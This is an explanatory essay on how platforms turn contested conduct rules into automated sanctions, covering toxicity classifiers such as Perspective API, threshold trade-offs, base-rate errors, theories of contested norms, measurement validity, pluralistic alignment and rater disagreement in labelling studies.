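# Value specification in AI systems that judge and sanction people in online communities

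## How a rule about conduct becomes an automated sanction

Online games, forums and social platforms publish rules about how members may treat one another, and many use software for the first round of enforcement. The software analyses messages, transcripts of speech or records of play and estimates whether someone has broken a rule. In some systems it also penalises that person before a human reviews the case. The penalty, or sanction, may be a warning, a mute, a feature restriction, a suspension or a ban.

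Rules against toxic, abusive or disrespectful behaviour are hard to automate because they are contested norms, meaning that informed members of the same community disagree about what the words mean and which cases they cover. Before a machine can apply such a rule, someone has to turn it into definitions, labelled examples, instructions, numerical cut-offs and penalties. This work is called value specification. The people who do it decide questions that the community has left open, and their decisions apply to everyone the system judges.

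### One message, from rule to appeal

In Riot Games' League of Legends, two teams of five fight each other, and teammates are often strangers. Suppose one player attacks an opponent who is standing under a defensive tower (a "dive") and dies. A teammate types, "worst dive I have ever seen, you are useless, uninstall".

The pipeline starts from a written rule. In the Community Pact, the code of conduct for all its games, Riot Games tells players to keep trash talk "about the game, not the person". Players may criticise a play, and a few bad words are "probably fine", but they may not attack someone's identity, threaten harm or pile up insults. The message first criticises the dive, which is allowed, and then insults the player with "you are useless", but it is a single outburst with no slur. Riot's reporting guide for League of Legends is stricter and lists insulting language directed at other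 players as reportable, with no exception for a single lapse. A reader could use Riot's own texts to defend either punishing the message or allowing it.

Engineers commonly use one of two methods to make a rule about conduct definite enough for a machine to apply. They can pay people, called raters, to label thousands or millions of examples, and then train a classifier to reproduce the labels. Or they can give a language model a written rule, called a policy prompt, and have it judge each case by that text. Either method can produce a toxicity score, which is a number for how likely people are to judge a single message toxic. The system acts when the score passes a threshold.

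Riot Games does not tell players which method it uses, but it does describe the process after a teammate files a report. The automated system analyses the chat log and match data, weighs the accused player's history of reports and issues a penalty. Riot Games' *Instant Feedback System FAQ* promises punishment within 15 minutes of the game's end, with chat or ranked-play restrictions for milder offences. The penalised player can then appeal to Player Support, where a person reviews the case.

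### How a classifier comes by its score

The best-documented toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free web service that Google's unit Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a piece of text and receives a score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and surveys 241 research papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of the discussion.

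In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) reconstructed how Jigsaw turned that definition into data. Crowd workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but the instructions to raters required only one of the two. Under those instructions, the uninstall message is toxic because it is rude, even if nobody would have quit over it.

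The training itself has two stages, which Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe for the later multilingual version. The engineers first had the model restore short hidden stretches of text, drawn in equal parts from a store of about 4.6 billion comments and messages and from a multilingual collection of web pages. This taught it the patterns of language without any labels. They then trained it on 38 million records that human raters had labelled. For a record with label *y* (1 for toxic, 0 for not) and a model output *s*, the standard penalty for this kind of task, cross-entropy, is

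−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)].

If the label is "toxic", the penalty is about 0.1 for an output of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an output of 0.1. Training adjusts the model's internal weights in small steps to reduce the total penalty. If eight in ten comments of a certain kind are labeled "toxic", the average penalty for them is lowest at *s* = 0.8.

This is why one can read the score as a probability. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, gives the example of "You are an idiot" scoring 0.8, meaning that eight out of ten people would find it toxic. The score predicts readers' reactions and does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

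Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for larger quotas in February 2026, and it offers no help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms moving to language models that apply policies written in ordinary language. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software, people who had relied on Perspective were advised to do the same. An operator that makes this change expresses the norm differently but still has to decide what the norm covers and when to act on it.

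### Scores on messages and scores on people

A toxicity score rates one message, but many games also keep a behaviour score, a running number that sums up a player's past reports, verdicts and conduct. The team game Dota 2 uses both kinds of judgement. When a player reports toxic chat during a match, the system analyses that chat at once and, if it confirms the report, mutes the offender for the rest of the game, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Dota 2's latest update gives you new tools to filter out jerks*. Every player also has a behaviour score and a communication score, each with a maximum of 12,000. According to Dota 2's *Behavior and Communication Scores*, a player whose communication score falls low enough loses text and voice chat. The behaviour score has cut-offs too, including 3,000 to play ranked matches and 5,000 to pause a game, according to ONE Esports.

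The person who sent the uninstall message could therefore be muted that night and also given a lower standing that carries over into later matches with other people. Jigsaw advised against using its product for the second purpose. Rieder and Skop found two "uses to avoid" in its documentation: fully automated moderation, and "character judgment", in which scores become part of a user's profile. Jigsaw objected to profiles on privacy grounds. Its research group, Conversation AI, wrote of automated moderation that "the models make too many errors".

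### Six choices

The people who run such a system make six choices when they turn a rule into a penalty, whether or not they write them down: what conduct the rule covers, whose judgement settles unclear cases, what context counts as evidence, what threshold triggers a sanction, how sanctions escalate, and who can reverse them.

Codes of conduct are often vague or unpublished. Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale*, searched for the codes of multiplayer games on Steam, the largest marketplace for PC games, and found them for 350 of 9,586 titles. More than 80% of those 350 games ban harassment and discrimination as well as cheating, but their passages on harm between players are often less specific than those on gameplay. Riot Games, whose rule on trash talk is unusually detailed, says in its glossary that "toxicity" is too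 broad a term and that it tries to avoid it. If an operator enforces a rule like Riot's with a general toxicity classifier, the classifier measures something other than what the rule prohibits.

Jigsaw built two families of models based on different people's judgements. Crowd workers supplied the labels for the toxicity score. For the other family, Jigsaw used 16 million comments that moderators at the *New York Times* had handled, along with the tags the moderators used in their own work, such as "incoherent" and "unsubstantial". A polite but empty comment could therefore get a low toxicity score and still be labelled "unsubstantial" by the second family. Raters also disagree with one another, and merging their labels into one hides how much. When a model applies a policy prompt, whoever writes the prompt sets the definition, and the model's interpretation settles the unclear cases.

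Context can change a verdict. Perspective scores each text alone, so its score cannot reflect that two players are old friends, or that one is responding to ten minutes of insults from the other. Riot Games gives its systems the whole chat log, but they "do not care who started the behavior", so provocation is no defence, and slurs are forbidden in any context. Recording limits can also remove context. Rocket League, a car-football game, keeps only the last five minutes of voice chat for reports, so a player who reports late may submit a reply without the taunt that came before it.

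Escalation rules determine how much harm a single error can do. Riot Games' penalties range from a warning to a ban on the player's physical device, depending on the severity of the offence and the player's past behaviour. Riot has no "three strikes" rule, so a serious first offence can lead to a permanent suspension, and a penalty may extend to the player's other accounts. Players whose behaviour improves can work their way back down to lighter penalties.

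Riot Games promises manual review on appeal but warns League of Legends players that it rarely lifts a penalty. Epic Games, the publisher of Fortnite, accepts appeals against communication bans only through an online portal, excludes some violations from appeal, and does not let its support staff override a ban. According to Netflix's *Games Moderation Appeals*, human moderators review reports before any sanction, and the company does not rely on automated systems alone.

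### The threshold as a value choice

An engineer can measure how often a classifier errs at each possible threshold, but the right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is.

Let *p* be the probability that a message violates the written rule. Let *w* be the cost of a wrongful sanction, here a sanction that the operator's own written rule does not support, and let *m* be the cost of a miss, a violation that goes unpunished. If the system sanctions, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*w*. If it lets the message pass, the expected cost is *pm*. Sanctioning is the cheaper option when

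(1 − *p*)*w* < *pm*, which rearranges to *p* > *w*/(*w* + *m*).

If muting an innocent player is nine times as bad as letting an insult go, the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. If the uninstall message has a *p* of 0.8, its author is muted under the second weighting but not the first, although the classifier and the evidence are the same. The wrongly muted player bears *w* and the insulted teammate bears most of *m*, so an operator that sets a threshold is weighing one person's interests against another's.

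The formula can also be reversed, since a threshold *t* implies that a wrongful sanction is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a miss. Chance and Chang use 0.5 for ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, and 0.7 for Perspective, which imply ratios of 1 and about 2.3. Coral, a comment system for news sites, had a default threshold of 0.8, which implies a ratio of 4. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on the sanction. When a comment scored above the threshold, Coral only warned the commenter and offered a chance to edit, then sent the comment to a human moderator if the new version still scored too high. A threshold of 0.8 would be far too low for automatic permanent bans, where *w* is much larger.

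In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would raise its thresholds for automated removal. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed content, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Meta later reported half as many moderation mistakes, but more bullying, harassment and violent content on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The formula predicts this trade-off, but Meta had also loosened its hate speech rules in the same period, so the effect of the thresholds alone is unclear from these figures.

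All of this assumes that *p* is calibrated, meaning that 80% of messages with a *p* of 0.8 violate the rule. Perspective's scores are not calibrated in this sense. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised them against a test set that was half toxic and half not, which no real chat resembles. Suppose a score is accurate on such a set and an operator applies it to a game where 1% of messages break the rule. By Bayes' rule, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, so a score of 0.9 means a probability of about 0.08. For a probability of 0.9, the operator would need a score of almost 0.999. Jigsaw also retrained its models without announcing every change. In one case that Hartmann and colleagues cite, rescoring a standard collection of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

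### Why rare violations produce many wrong flags

The same arithmetic affects any detector that looks for something uncommon. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 chat messages, or 1%, violate the rule. The detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages.

| | Violates the rule | Does not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
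| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 48% of flagged messages (9,000 of 18,900) are violations, because harmless messages outnumber violations 99 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Under the threshold rule, a flag alone justifies a sanction only if a wrongful sanction does less harm than a missed violation. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless messages, a tenth of its present rate.

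An operator can therefore describe the same system's errors in two very different ways. In the example, wrong flags make up less than 1% of all messages but more than half of all flags. Meta publishes both kinds of figure. For the third quarter of 2025, Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, and that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. By Meta's own reading of its rules, then, roughly one in eleven Facebook removals was a mistake.

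In games that examine chat only after a report, a larger share of the examined messages violate the rule. If that share is 30%, the same detector is right about 97% of the time when it flags a message. The true figure is probably lower, because the harmless messages that get reported tend to be heated, like the remark about the dive, and a classifier is more likely to misjudge those than a "good luck" at the start of a match.

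Errors also add up as a person keeps playing. If a system checks every message, not only reported ones, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, with each error independent of the others, a player who sends 200 harmless messages has an 87% chance of at least one wrong flag. If each flag lowers a behaviour score, talkative players will lose standing faster than quiet ones who behave equally well.

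## Theories of how to specify a norm that people dispute

The threshold formula requires *p*, the probability that a message violates the rule. If informed people disagree about what the rule covers, *p* depends on whose reading the system uses, and making the classifier more accurate does not settle which reading that should be. Philosophers, legal theorists and measurement researchers have explained in different ways why such disagreements last.

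Suppose two friends are playing an online shooter with a stranger the game has assigned to their team, and all three share a voice channel. One friend misses an easy shot, and the other says, "You are garbage, go back to the tutorial." The friend laughs, because they have talked like this for years. The stranger started playing last week, has missed many easy shots herself, and expects to be insulted next. She reports the speaker for toxic behaviour. The recording is clear, and nobody disputes the facts.

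### Disputes that better evidence does not end

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) wrote in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people who disagree about whether a picture was painted in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, while people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may not agree on what "work of art" means. He argued that art, democracy and social justice are "essentially contested", meaning that no argument can resolve the disputes about their proper use, even though each side has respectable arguments and evidence.

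Gallie gave five conditions that define an essentially contested concept. The concept must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and new circumstances must be able to change unpredictably what counts as success. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept and have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie added two conditions to distinguish such concepts from merely confused ones. All sides must accept the authority of a common exemplar, such as an admired team or tradition, and their rivalry must plausibly help sustain or develop its achievement.

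People use "toxic" to condemn others, so the word meets the first condition only through a positive counterpart such as good sportsmanship. Good sportsmanship includes good humour, restraint, competitive spirit and consideration for whoever is present. The friends rank good humour first, while the stranger ranks consideration first. It is more doubtful that they share an exemplar, since the friends may have learned how to play from years of private matches and the stranger from school sport. If so, they may be using one word for two concepts.

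An operator can check whether a dispute is only a confusion by splitting the disputed word into separate questions, such as whether the speaker meant to hurt his friend and whether the remark made a newcomer feel unwelcome. All three players could agree that he meant no hurt and that the newcomer felt unwelcome. If that ends the quarrel, it was a confusion. If they still disagree about which answer should decide the case, more recordings and more labels are unlikely to help. Gallie still saw some use for argument in such disputes, because a good argument can rationally convert someone who was already wavering, and committed opponents can feel its force without changing sides.

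### Open texture

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described two ways for a father to teach his son to take off his hat in church. The father can take off his own hat and tell the boy to watch, or he can state a rule. Engineers use the first method when they train a classifier on labelled examples and the second when they write a policy prompt. A boy who learns by example has to guess which details matter, such as which hand to use. Hart argued that stating a rule reduces this guessing but does not end it.

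Hart used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates and a child's electric toy car have only some of a car's features, so it is unclear whether the rule covers them. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture". Further rules of interpretation cannot remove it, because they contain general words too.

Hart gave two reasons why rule-makers cannot settle every case in advance. The first is "relative ignorance of fact", meaning that they cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. The second is "relative indeterminacy of aim", meaning that when they ban vehicles from a park, they have not yet decided how much quiet to give up for the pleasure of children with toy cars. An operator with millions of recorded matches is far less ignorant of fact than Hart's legislator, because it can count how often friends insult each other in front of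 strangers and how many of those strangers quit. But someone still has to choose how much of the friends' fun to sacrifice to keep one more newcomer. Operators can avoid the choice by freezing the meaning of a word, such as by treating "garbage" as an insult in every context, but Hart objected that this settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

Lon Fuller replied to Hart that even the plain cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether a ban on vehicles in a park would apply to a working Second World War truck that local patriots wanted to mount there as a memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads this as an attack on Hart's idea that a rule has a "core" of cases that language alone can settle. The friend's remark is probably a similar case. "You are garbage" is an insult in ordinary English, but whether a rule against insults should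 cover it depends on whether the rule exists to protect the person addressed or everyone who sees the remark.

Some conduct is easier to write rules for. Hart thought a firm rule against killing works because very few circumstances change our view of a killing, and those few, such as self-defence, are easy to name. The same is true of a threat to come to another player's house. Banter is closer to his example of "reasonable care" on the road, where the right conduct varies so much with the situation that the law sets a general standard and leaves courts to decide what it requires in each case.

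### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers call a norm a rule if its content is fixed in advance ("do not tell another player to uninstall"), and a standard if its content is decided when someone judges a case ("be respectful"). *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write but standards usually cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. If a rule costs *F* more to write and saves *c* each time someone applies it, the savings cover the extra cost after *F*/*c* cases. This favours rules on large platforms, because they judge so many messages.

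Language models weaken part of this argument, because a model can apply "be respectful" to a million messages for little more than it costs to apply a precise rule. But players still have trouble telling what a vague norm requires, and Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow a norm if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. The speaker in the voice channel cannot know whether banter counts as respectful until the model has judged him.

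Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates two properties of a norm, how finely it distinguishes kinds of conduct and when someone supplies that detail. A policy prompt can contain pages of distinctions between banter in private and banter in front of strangers, all written before any case arises. If the operator keeps the prompt secret, players cannot adjust to those distinctions, so the norm is as unpredictable to them as a standard. Players could adjust to a simple published rule such as "No insults on open voice channels", but it would punish friends for banter even when every stranger present enjoyed the joke, and it would miss a sneering "nice shot".

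### What a toxicity score measures

A score that triggers sanctions is a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied social science methods for checking measurements to computer systems. They call an abstraction that nobody can observe directly a construct, and the way a system infers it from observable things an operationalisation. Toxicity is a construct, and "the share of raters who chose 'toxic'" is one operationalisation of it.

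A measure that poorly matches what it is meant to capture can do serious harm. In one case, US health-care programmes tried to identify the patients with the greatest needs by predicting whose care would cost the most. Care for Black patients had cost less than care for white patients with comparable needs, partly because Black patients had less access to it, and they made up only 18% of the patients one model selected.

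Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each of which suggests a check on a toxicity score for voice chat.

| Aspect | What it requires | A check for the friends' case |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Results look plausible | Threats score higher than "good game" |
| Content | The measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | The score reflects who is listening, if that matters to the norm |
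| Convergent | Results agree with measures that have already passed such checks | Scores match the verdicts of trained reviewers who heard the whole match |
| Discriminant | Results do not track unrelated things | Swearing or an accent alone does not raise the score |
| Predictive | Results predict related facts that the measure did not use | Strangers who hear high-scoring talk leave more often |
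| Hypothesis | Results support well-founded ideas about the construct | The same words upset friends less than strangers |
| Consequential | The effects of using the measure are acceptable | Friends do not fall silent for fear of a mute |

Averaging more readings from an unbiased ruler gives a better estimate of a person's height, because each reading equals the true height plus a random error. Labels for the friend's remark may have no single true value to estimate. Suppose 60% of raters judge by the effect on bystanders and call it toxic, while 40% judge by the speaker's intent and do not. As more raters are added, the average label (1 for toxic, 0 for not) approaches 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.15 for ten raters and about 0.005 for 10,000. The operator can then estimate more precisely how many people hold each view, but still can't tell from the labels which view to enforce.

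This problem remains when a language model replaces the raters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges, and distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A model that gives the friend's remark the same score every time has little random error, but it may still have a systematic error, such as measuring rudeness when the norm concerns exclusion.

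Jacobs and Wallach ask designers to state which understanding of a construct they are measuring, whereas some traditions of measurement require everyone to agree on the construct first. An operator could define toxicity as hostility towards the person addressed, or as speech likely to make a newcomer feel unwelcome. The friend's remark scores low on the first definition and high on the second, and either can be measured validly. Choosing between them is a dispute about values, and Jacobs and Wallach object when designers conduct such disputes in mathematical terms, because the people affected can then hardly take part.

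### Whose standard?

A platform can say that its published standard decides. Everyone can read the same text before playing, the company can apply it consistently, and critics know whom to blame. Xbox's *Community Standards* permit "lighthearted banter" about the game but forbid personalised, disruptive behaviour and anything "likely to make someone feel unwelcome or unsafe". Their examples accept "That was some serious potato aim. Get wrecked" but say that a version that adds a profanity and calls the player "trash" goes too far. By that comparison, "you are garbage" is harassment. But Xbox also tells players to save unsavoury jokes for "people you know will enjoy them", which could allow the remark because the friend enjoyed it.

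Hart would have expected the written rule to leave some cases undecided. The company can respond by deciding hard cases openly and adding them to the rule. Microsoft, which owns Xbox, did something like this in 2019, when it changed the wording to ban offensive trash talk explicitly and offered milder alternatives, according to The Next Web's *Xbox enshrines wholesome ‘trash talk’ in its community standards* (2019). None of the sample lines mentions who is listening, and Xbox could add one that does. Such additions address vagueness, but they do much less for players who understand the rule and think the company chose the wrong values.

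Those players might prefer the judgement of a representative majority, because it counts every member equally and does not depend on the taste of a few employees. Gallie's main illustration gives a reason not to treat that judgement as correct. He imagined a bowling championship without points or judges, in which each team has its own style and supporters argue about which team plays best. At any given time one team has the most supporters, and everyone may acknowledge it as the "effective champions", but the other teams' supporters can still reasonably maintain that their own team plays better.

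Majority votes on single cases may also produce a policy that no one supports. If three members each reject a different one of three jokes and accept the other two, each joke has majority support, but no member supports all three. Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, analysed answers to an online game by David Turner in which players decide which things violate a "no vehicles in the park" rule. The 36,902 respondents gave 9,432 different sets of answers, and only 11.7% chose the most popular set. The second and third most popular sets differed only on a broken wartime tank in a memorial, a case similar to Fuller's truck.

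These figures exaggerate the disagreement about any single case. If 90% of people gave the majority answer to each of 20 questions, and their answers to different questions were independent, only 12% would give the majority answer to all 20. The figures do show that an operator cannot assume that most members support the whole list of majority verdicts.

Majority voting can be defended as a way to reach a decision when a community has to act, even if a vote does not settle what "toxic" means. Outvoted players can accept a verdict as binding while thinking it mistaken. This defense is good where people win some votes and lose others, but weak for a minority that loses every time because its ordinary speech offends the majority.

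Letting each community apply its own norms protects such groups. A server for old friends can allow insults that a beginners' server forbids, and people can choose where they play. But members of a community also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026), 21 raters from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities judged posts containing slurs that members of their own community have reclaimed. Their agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample was small and recruited through networks for AI researchers, so the numbers may not hold for whole communities. They are still evidence against assuming that any member can speak for the group's norm.

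Boundaries between communities also cause trouble. Luu describes friends who tried Mastodon, a network of separately run servers, and found that whichever server they joined blocked someone they wanted to follow. In the voice channel, the game has put two communities into one match. The best reply is to apply local norms only in spaces that people choose, such as a private party, and a common rule wherever the game brings strangers together. The friends may then say what they like in private, but somebody still has to write the common rule.

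People who cannot agree on that rule may agree on a fair procedure for applying and changing it. The operator would give the speaker notice of the rule, reasons for any sanction and a review by someone who did not make the first decision. If it did nothing, it would have to explain why to the stranger. Hart described a similar arrangement for regulating industry, in which a legislature that cannot define a "fair rate" leaves the details to a body that may hear both sides before settling them. Gallie gives another reason to hear opponents. He argues that someone who recognises a concept as essentially contested should treat rival uses of it as having permanent value as criticism of their own use. Studies of perceived fairness examine whether sanctioned people accept an adverse decision more readily after such a procedure.

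A careful procedure can still enforce a bad rule. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Banned for Being* (2023) accuses game companies of penalising players from historically marginalised groups for asserting their identities or answering harassment. It recommends robust notice and appeals, but adds that companies must also change the rules themselves. A reviewer who faithfully applies a rule against naming one's identity will uphold the ban. Defenders of procedure can reply that players should be able to challenge the rule as well as the verdict. This is convincing, but a reviewer still needs some standard to apply now, even if the community later changes it, so procedure complements the other answers rather than replacing them.

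### Pluralism when the output is a sanction

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) considers how an AI system could serve people with different values. It criticises training methods that fit a model to the average human preference and treat variation as noise. It defines three kinds of pluralistic model, mainly with language models in mind.

An Overton-pluralistic model answers a question *x* with the whole set of reasonable answers, *W*(*x*). An answer is reasonable if inconclusive evidence supports it or significant parts of the population would agree with it. If asked about the friend's remark, the model would explain both why it was harmless and why it was unwelcoming. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to answer this way, whereas an earlier system combined several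 community-specific models and a summariser. But a system that sanctions people must still choose whether to mute the speaker. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that Overton-pluralistic answers need to be long. Such a model could help a human reviewer prepare a decision, or show that a case has more than one reasonable verdict and that software should not decide it alone.

A steerable model takes the question and a chosen perspective *a*, such as a culture, a value or a community's code, and gives a response that faithfully reflects *a*. This suits sanctions better, because a single perspective can produce a single verdict. However, accurate outputs don't prove that the model follows the perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which applies the idea to organisations' own policies, found that in one domain models with similar output accuracy differed greatly in how well their decision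 process matched the organisation's values. For example, a model might reproduce a server's past verdicts by reacting to swear words, and then misjudge two friends who swear affectionately. The operator must also choose *a*, and that choice decides the verdict when the friends' norms allow the swearing but the stranger's norms forbid it.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. Suppose 34% of players think the friend's remark deserves a mute and 66% do not. A system that matched this distribution would mute the speaker 34% of the time. Two people who made the same remark in the same circumstances would have a 45% chance (2 × 0.34 × 0.66) of being treated differently, and any reason the operator gave for muting one would apply equally to the other.

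The lottery also pleases fewer people than a policy of never muting. A randomly chosen player has a 66% chance of agreeing with that policy, but only a 55% chance of agreeing with the lottery's verdict (0.34² + 0.66²). If the friends joke like this on ten evenings, with an independent draw each time, the speaker has a 98% chance of being muted at least once for conduct that two-thirds of players would leave unpunished.

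Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for tasks such as simulating populations and piloting surveys. They do not propose punishing people by lottery, and they warn that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour "needs to be tightly controlled". An operator could instead convert the 34% into a lighter penalty for everyone, such as a warning. This would treat similar cases the same way, but it would still penalise people whom most players consider innocent. Jury learning has the same limit, because it predicts how individual raters would vote and the operator must still turn those votes into one verdict. The 34% is more useful as a reason to send the case to a person.

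### Filters people choose and sanctions that bind others

Much of this difficulty disappears if each listener decides what to hear. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism and lists methods that adapt a model to a user's preferences from little information. A voice filter built this way could remove insults for the stranger and leave the friends' conversation intact. If 34% of players want such a filter, they can switch it on, and the system then reflects the spread of opinion exactly, without a lottery or punishment.

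Xbox players can mute or block someone, which changes only their own contact with that person. The company can also suspend a player's access to voice, text or multiplayer games, which affects everyone who might have wanted to play or talk with them. A filter that the listener controls therefore needs much less justification than a suspension, and its mistakes do less harm because the listener can switch it off.

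Filters also have drawbacks. In a team game, a player who mutes a rude teammate loses that teammate's warnings about the enemy, and may have to keep adjusting filters because of someone else's rudeness. Filters cannot stop harm that does not depend on what the target hears. If the speaker posts the stranger's home address or recruits others to follow her from match to match, muting him will not protect her, so the operator has to apply a standard that binds him whether or not he accepts it.

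## Labelling studies: who disagrees about toxicity, and why

An operator that wants one standard for everyone often begins by asking people to label examples. When two raters label the same message differently, one may have clicked the wrong button, or they may disagree about how people should treat each other. More careful raters would make fewer wrong clicks but would still disagree about conduct. Labelling studies measure how much raters disagree, and the better ones also test why.

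In a typical study, researchers collect messages, write a question with fixed answers, recruit raters and show each message to several of them. They discard the work of raters who fail attention checks. Then they either merge the remaining labels into one verdict per message or keep them separate to compare the raters.

The choice of messages strongly affects how much disagreement a study finds. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people scored each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and all five gave the same score for only 15% of the comments. But the researchers had chosen more comments of the kind that split raters in a pilot, and they counted even a difference between "slightly"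 and "moderately" toxic as disagreement. The other 85% is therefore weak evidence of how often people would disagree about ordinary chat.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs of raters who chose the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters read 1,000 messages and each calls 25 of them toxic, but never the same ones. They agree on 95% of the messages, all of which both raters called non-toxic.

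Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement *D*ₑ that would result if someone shuffled all the labels at random among the messages:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ.

In this invented example, three raters label six messages from a game, with 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic.

| Message | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
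| "Good game" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| "Push left" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| "Nice shot" (after a miss) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| "You are garbage, go back to the tutorial" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| "You are useless, uninstall" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| "I know where you live" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |

Six of the 18 pairs disagree, so *D*ₒ is 6/18, or 0.333. Of the 18 labels, 8 are "toxic" and 10 are not. The chance that two labels drawn at random from these 18 differ is 2 × (8/18) × (10/17), so *D*ₑ is 0.523. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.333/0.523, or 0.36. In a table this small, a single label can change alpha a lot. If Chloe had also called the "garbage" remark toxic, alpha would have been 0.58.

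An alpha of 1 means the raters agree on every message. At 0.5 they disagree half as often as they would if their labels were shuffled, at 0 they disagree just as often, and below 0 they disagree more often. The two raters who never flagged the same message have an alpha of about −0.03 despite agreeing on 95% of messages. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high. Some studies instead use Fleiss' kappa or Cohen's kappa, which also correct for chance and can be read in much the same way.

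### Why raters disagree

Alpha measures how much raters disagree but does not show the cause. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on labelling online toxicity and groups the causes of disagreement under differences between raters, problems with the comment, unclear instructions and randomness. An operator also needs to know what would reduce each kind of disagreement, so the table sorts the main causes by what would reduce them, using the remark "nice shot" from the example.

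| Source | How it could split two raters | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | One rater clicks the wrong answer | A second look |
| Unclear text | The player typed "n1 sh0t", and one rater cannot read it | Raters who know the slang |
| Missing context | One rater does not know that the teammate had just missed | A record of the match |
| Different readings of the instructions | One rater thinks "toxic" includes sarcasm, and the other thinks it means open insults | A more detailed rule |
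| Different values | Both see a deliberate sneer, but one thinks players should put up with it | Nothing the researcher can supply |

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call disagreement "reducible" if it shrinks when raters get more context, time or expertise. They warn that it is hard to separate from differences of opinion, which do not shrink. A single comment can produce both kinds of disagreement. If someone quotes an insult to criticise it, a rater may overlook the quotation marks, lack the earlier message, or believe that nobody should repeat the insult at all.

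Labelling instructions cause disagreement partly because people understand the key words differently. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a post is toxic. Of the 79 whose answers they kept, about 60% mentioned insults or demeaning language, a third mentioned attacks on someone's identity, and 19% mentioned profanity. The term "hate speech" is no clearer. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, collected 98 definitions of it from academic papers, laws and online platforms.

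Raters still disagree about toxicity when they have more context. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three fluent speakers of each of six languages read Reddit comments within their original conversations and judged whether the comments might come across as toxic. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. The experts who labelled the English and Dutch comments did not agree with one another more than the students who labelled the rest.

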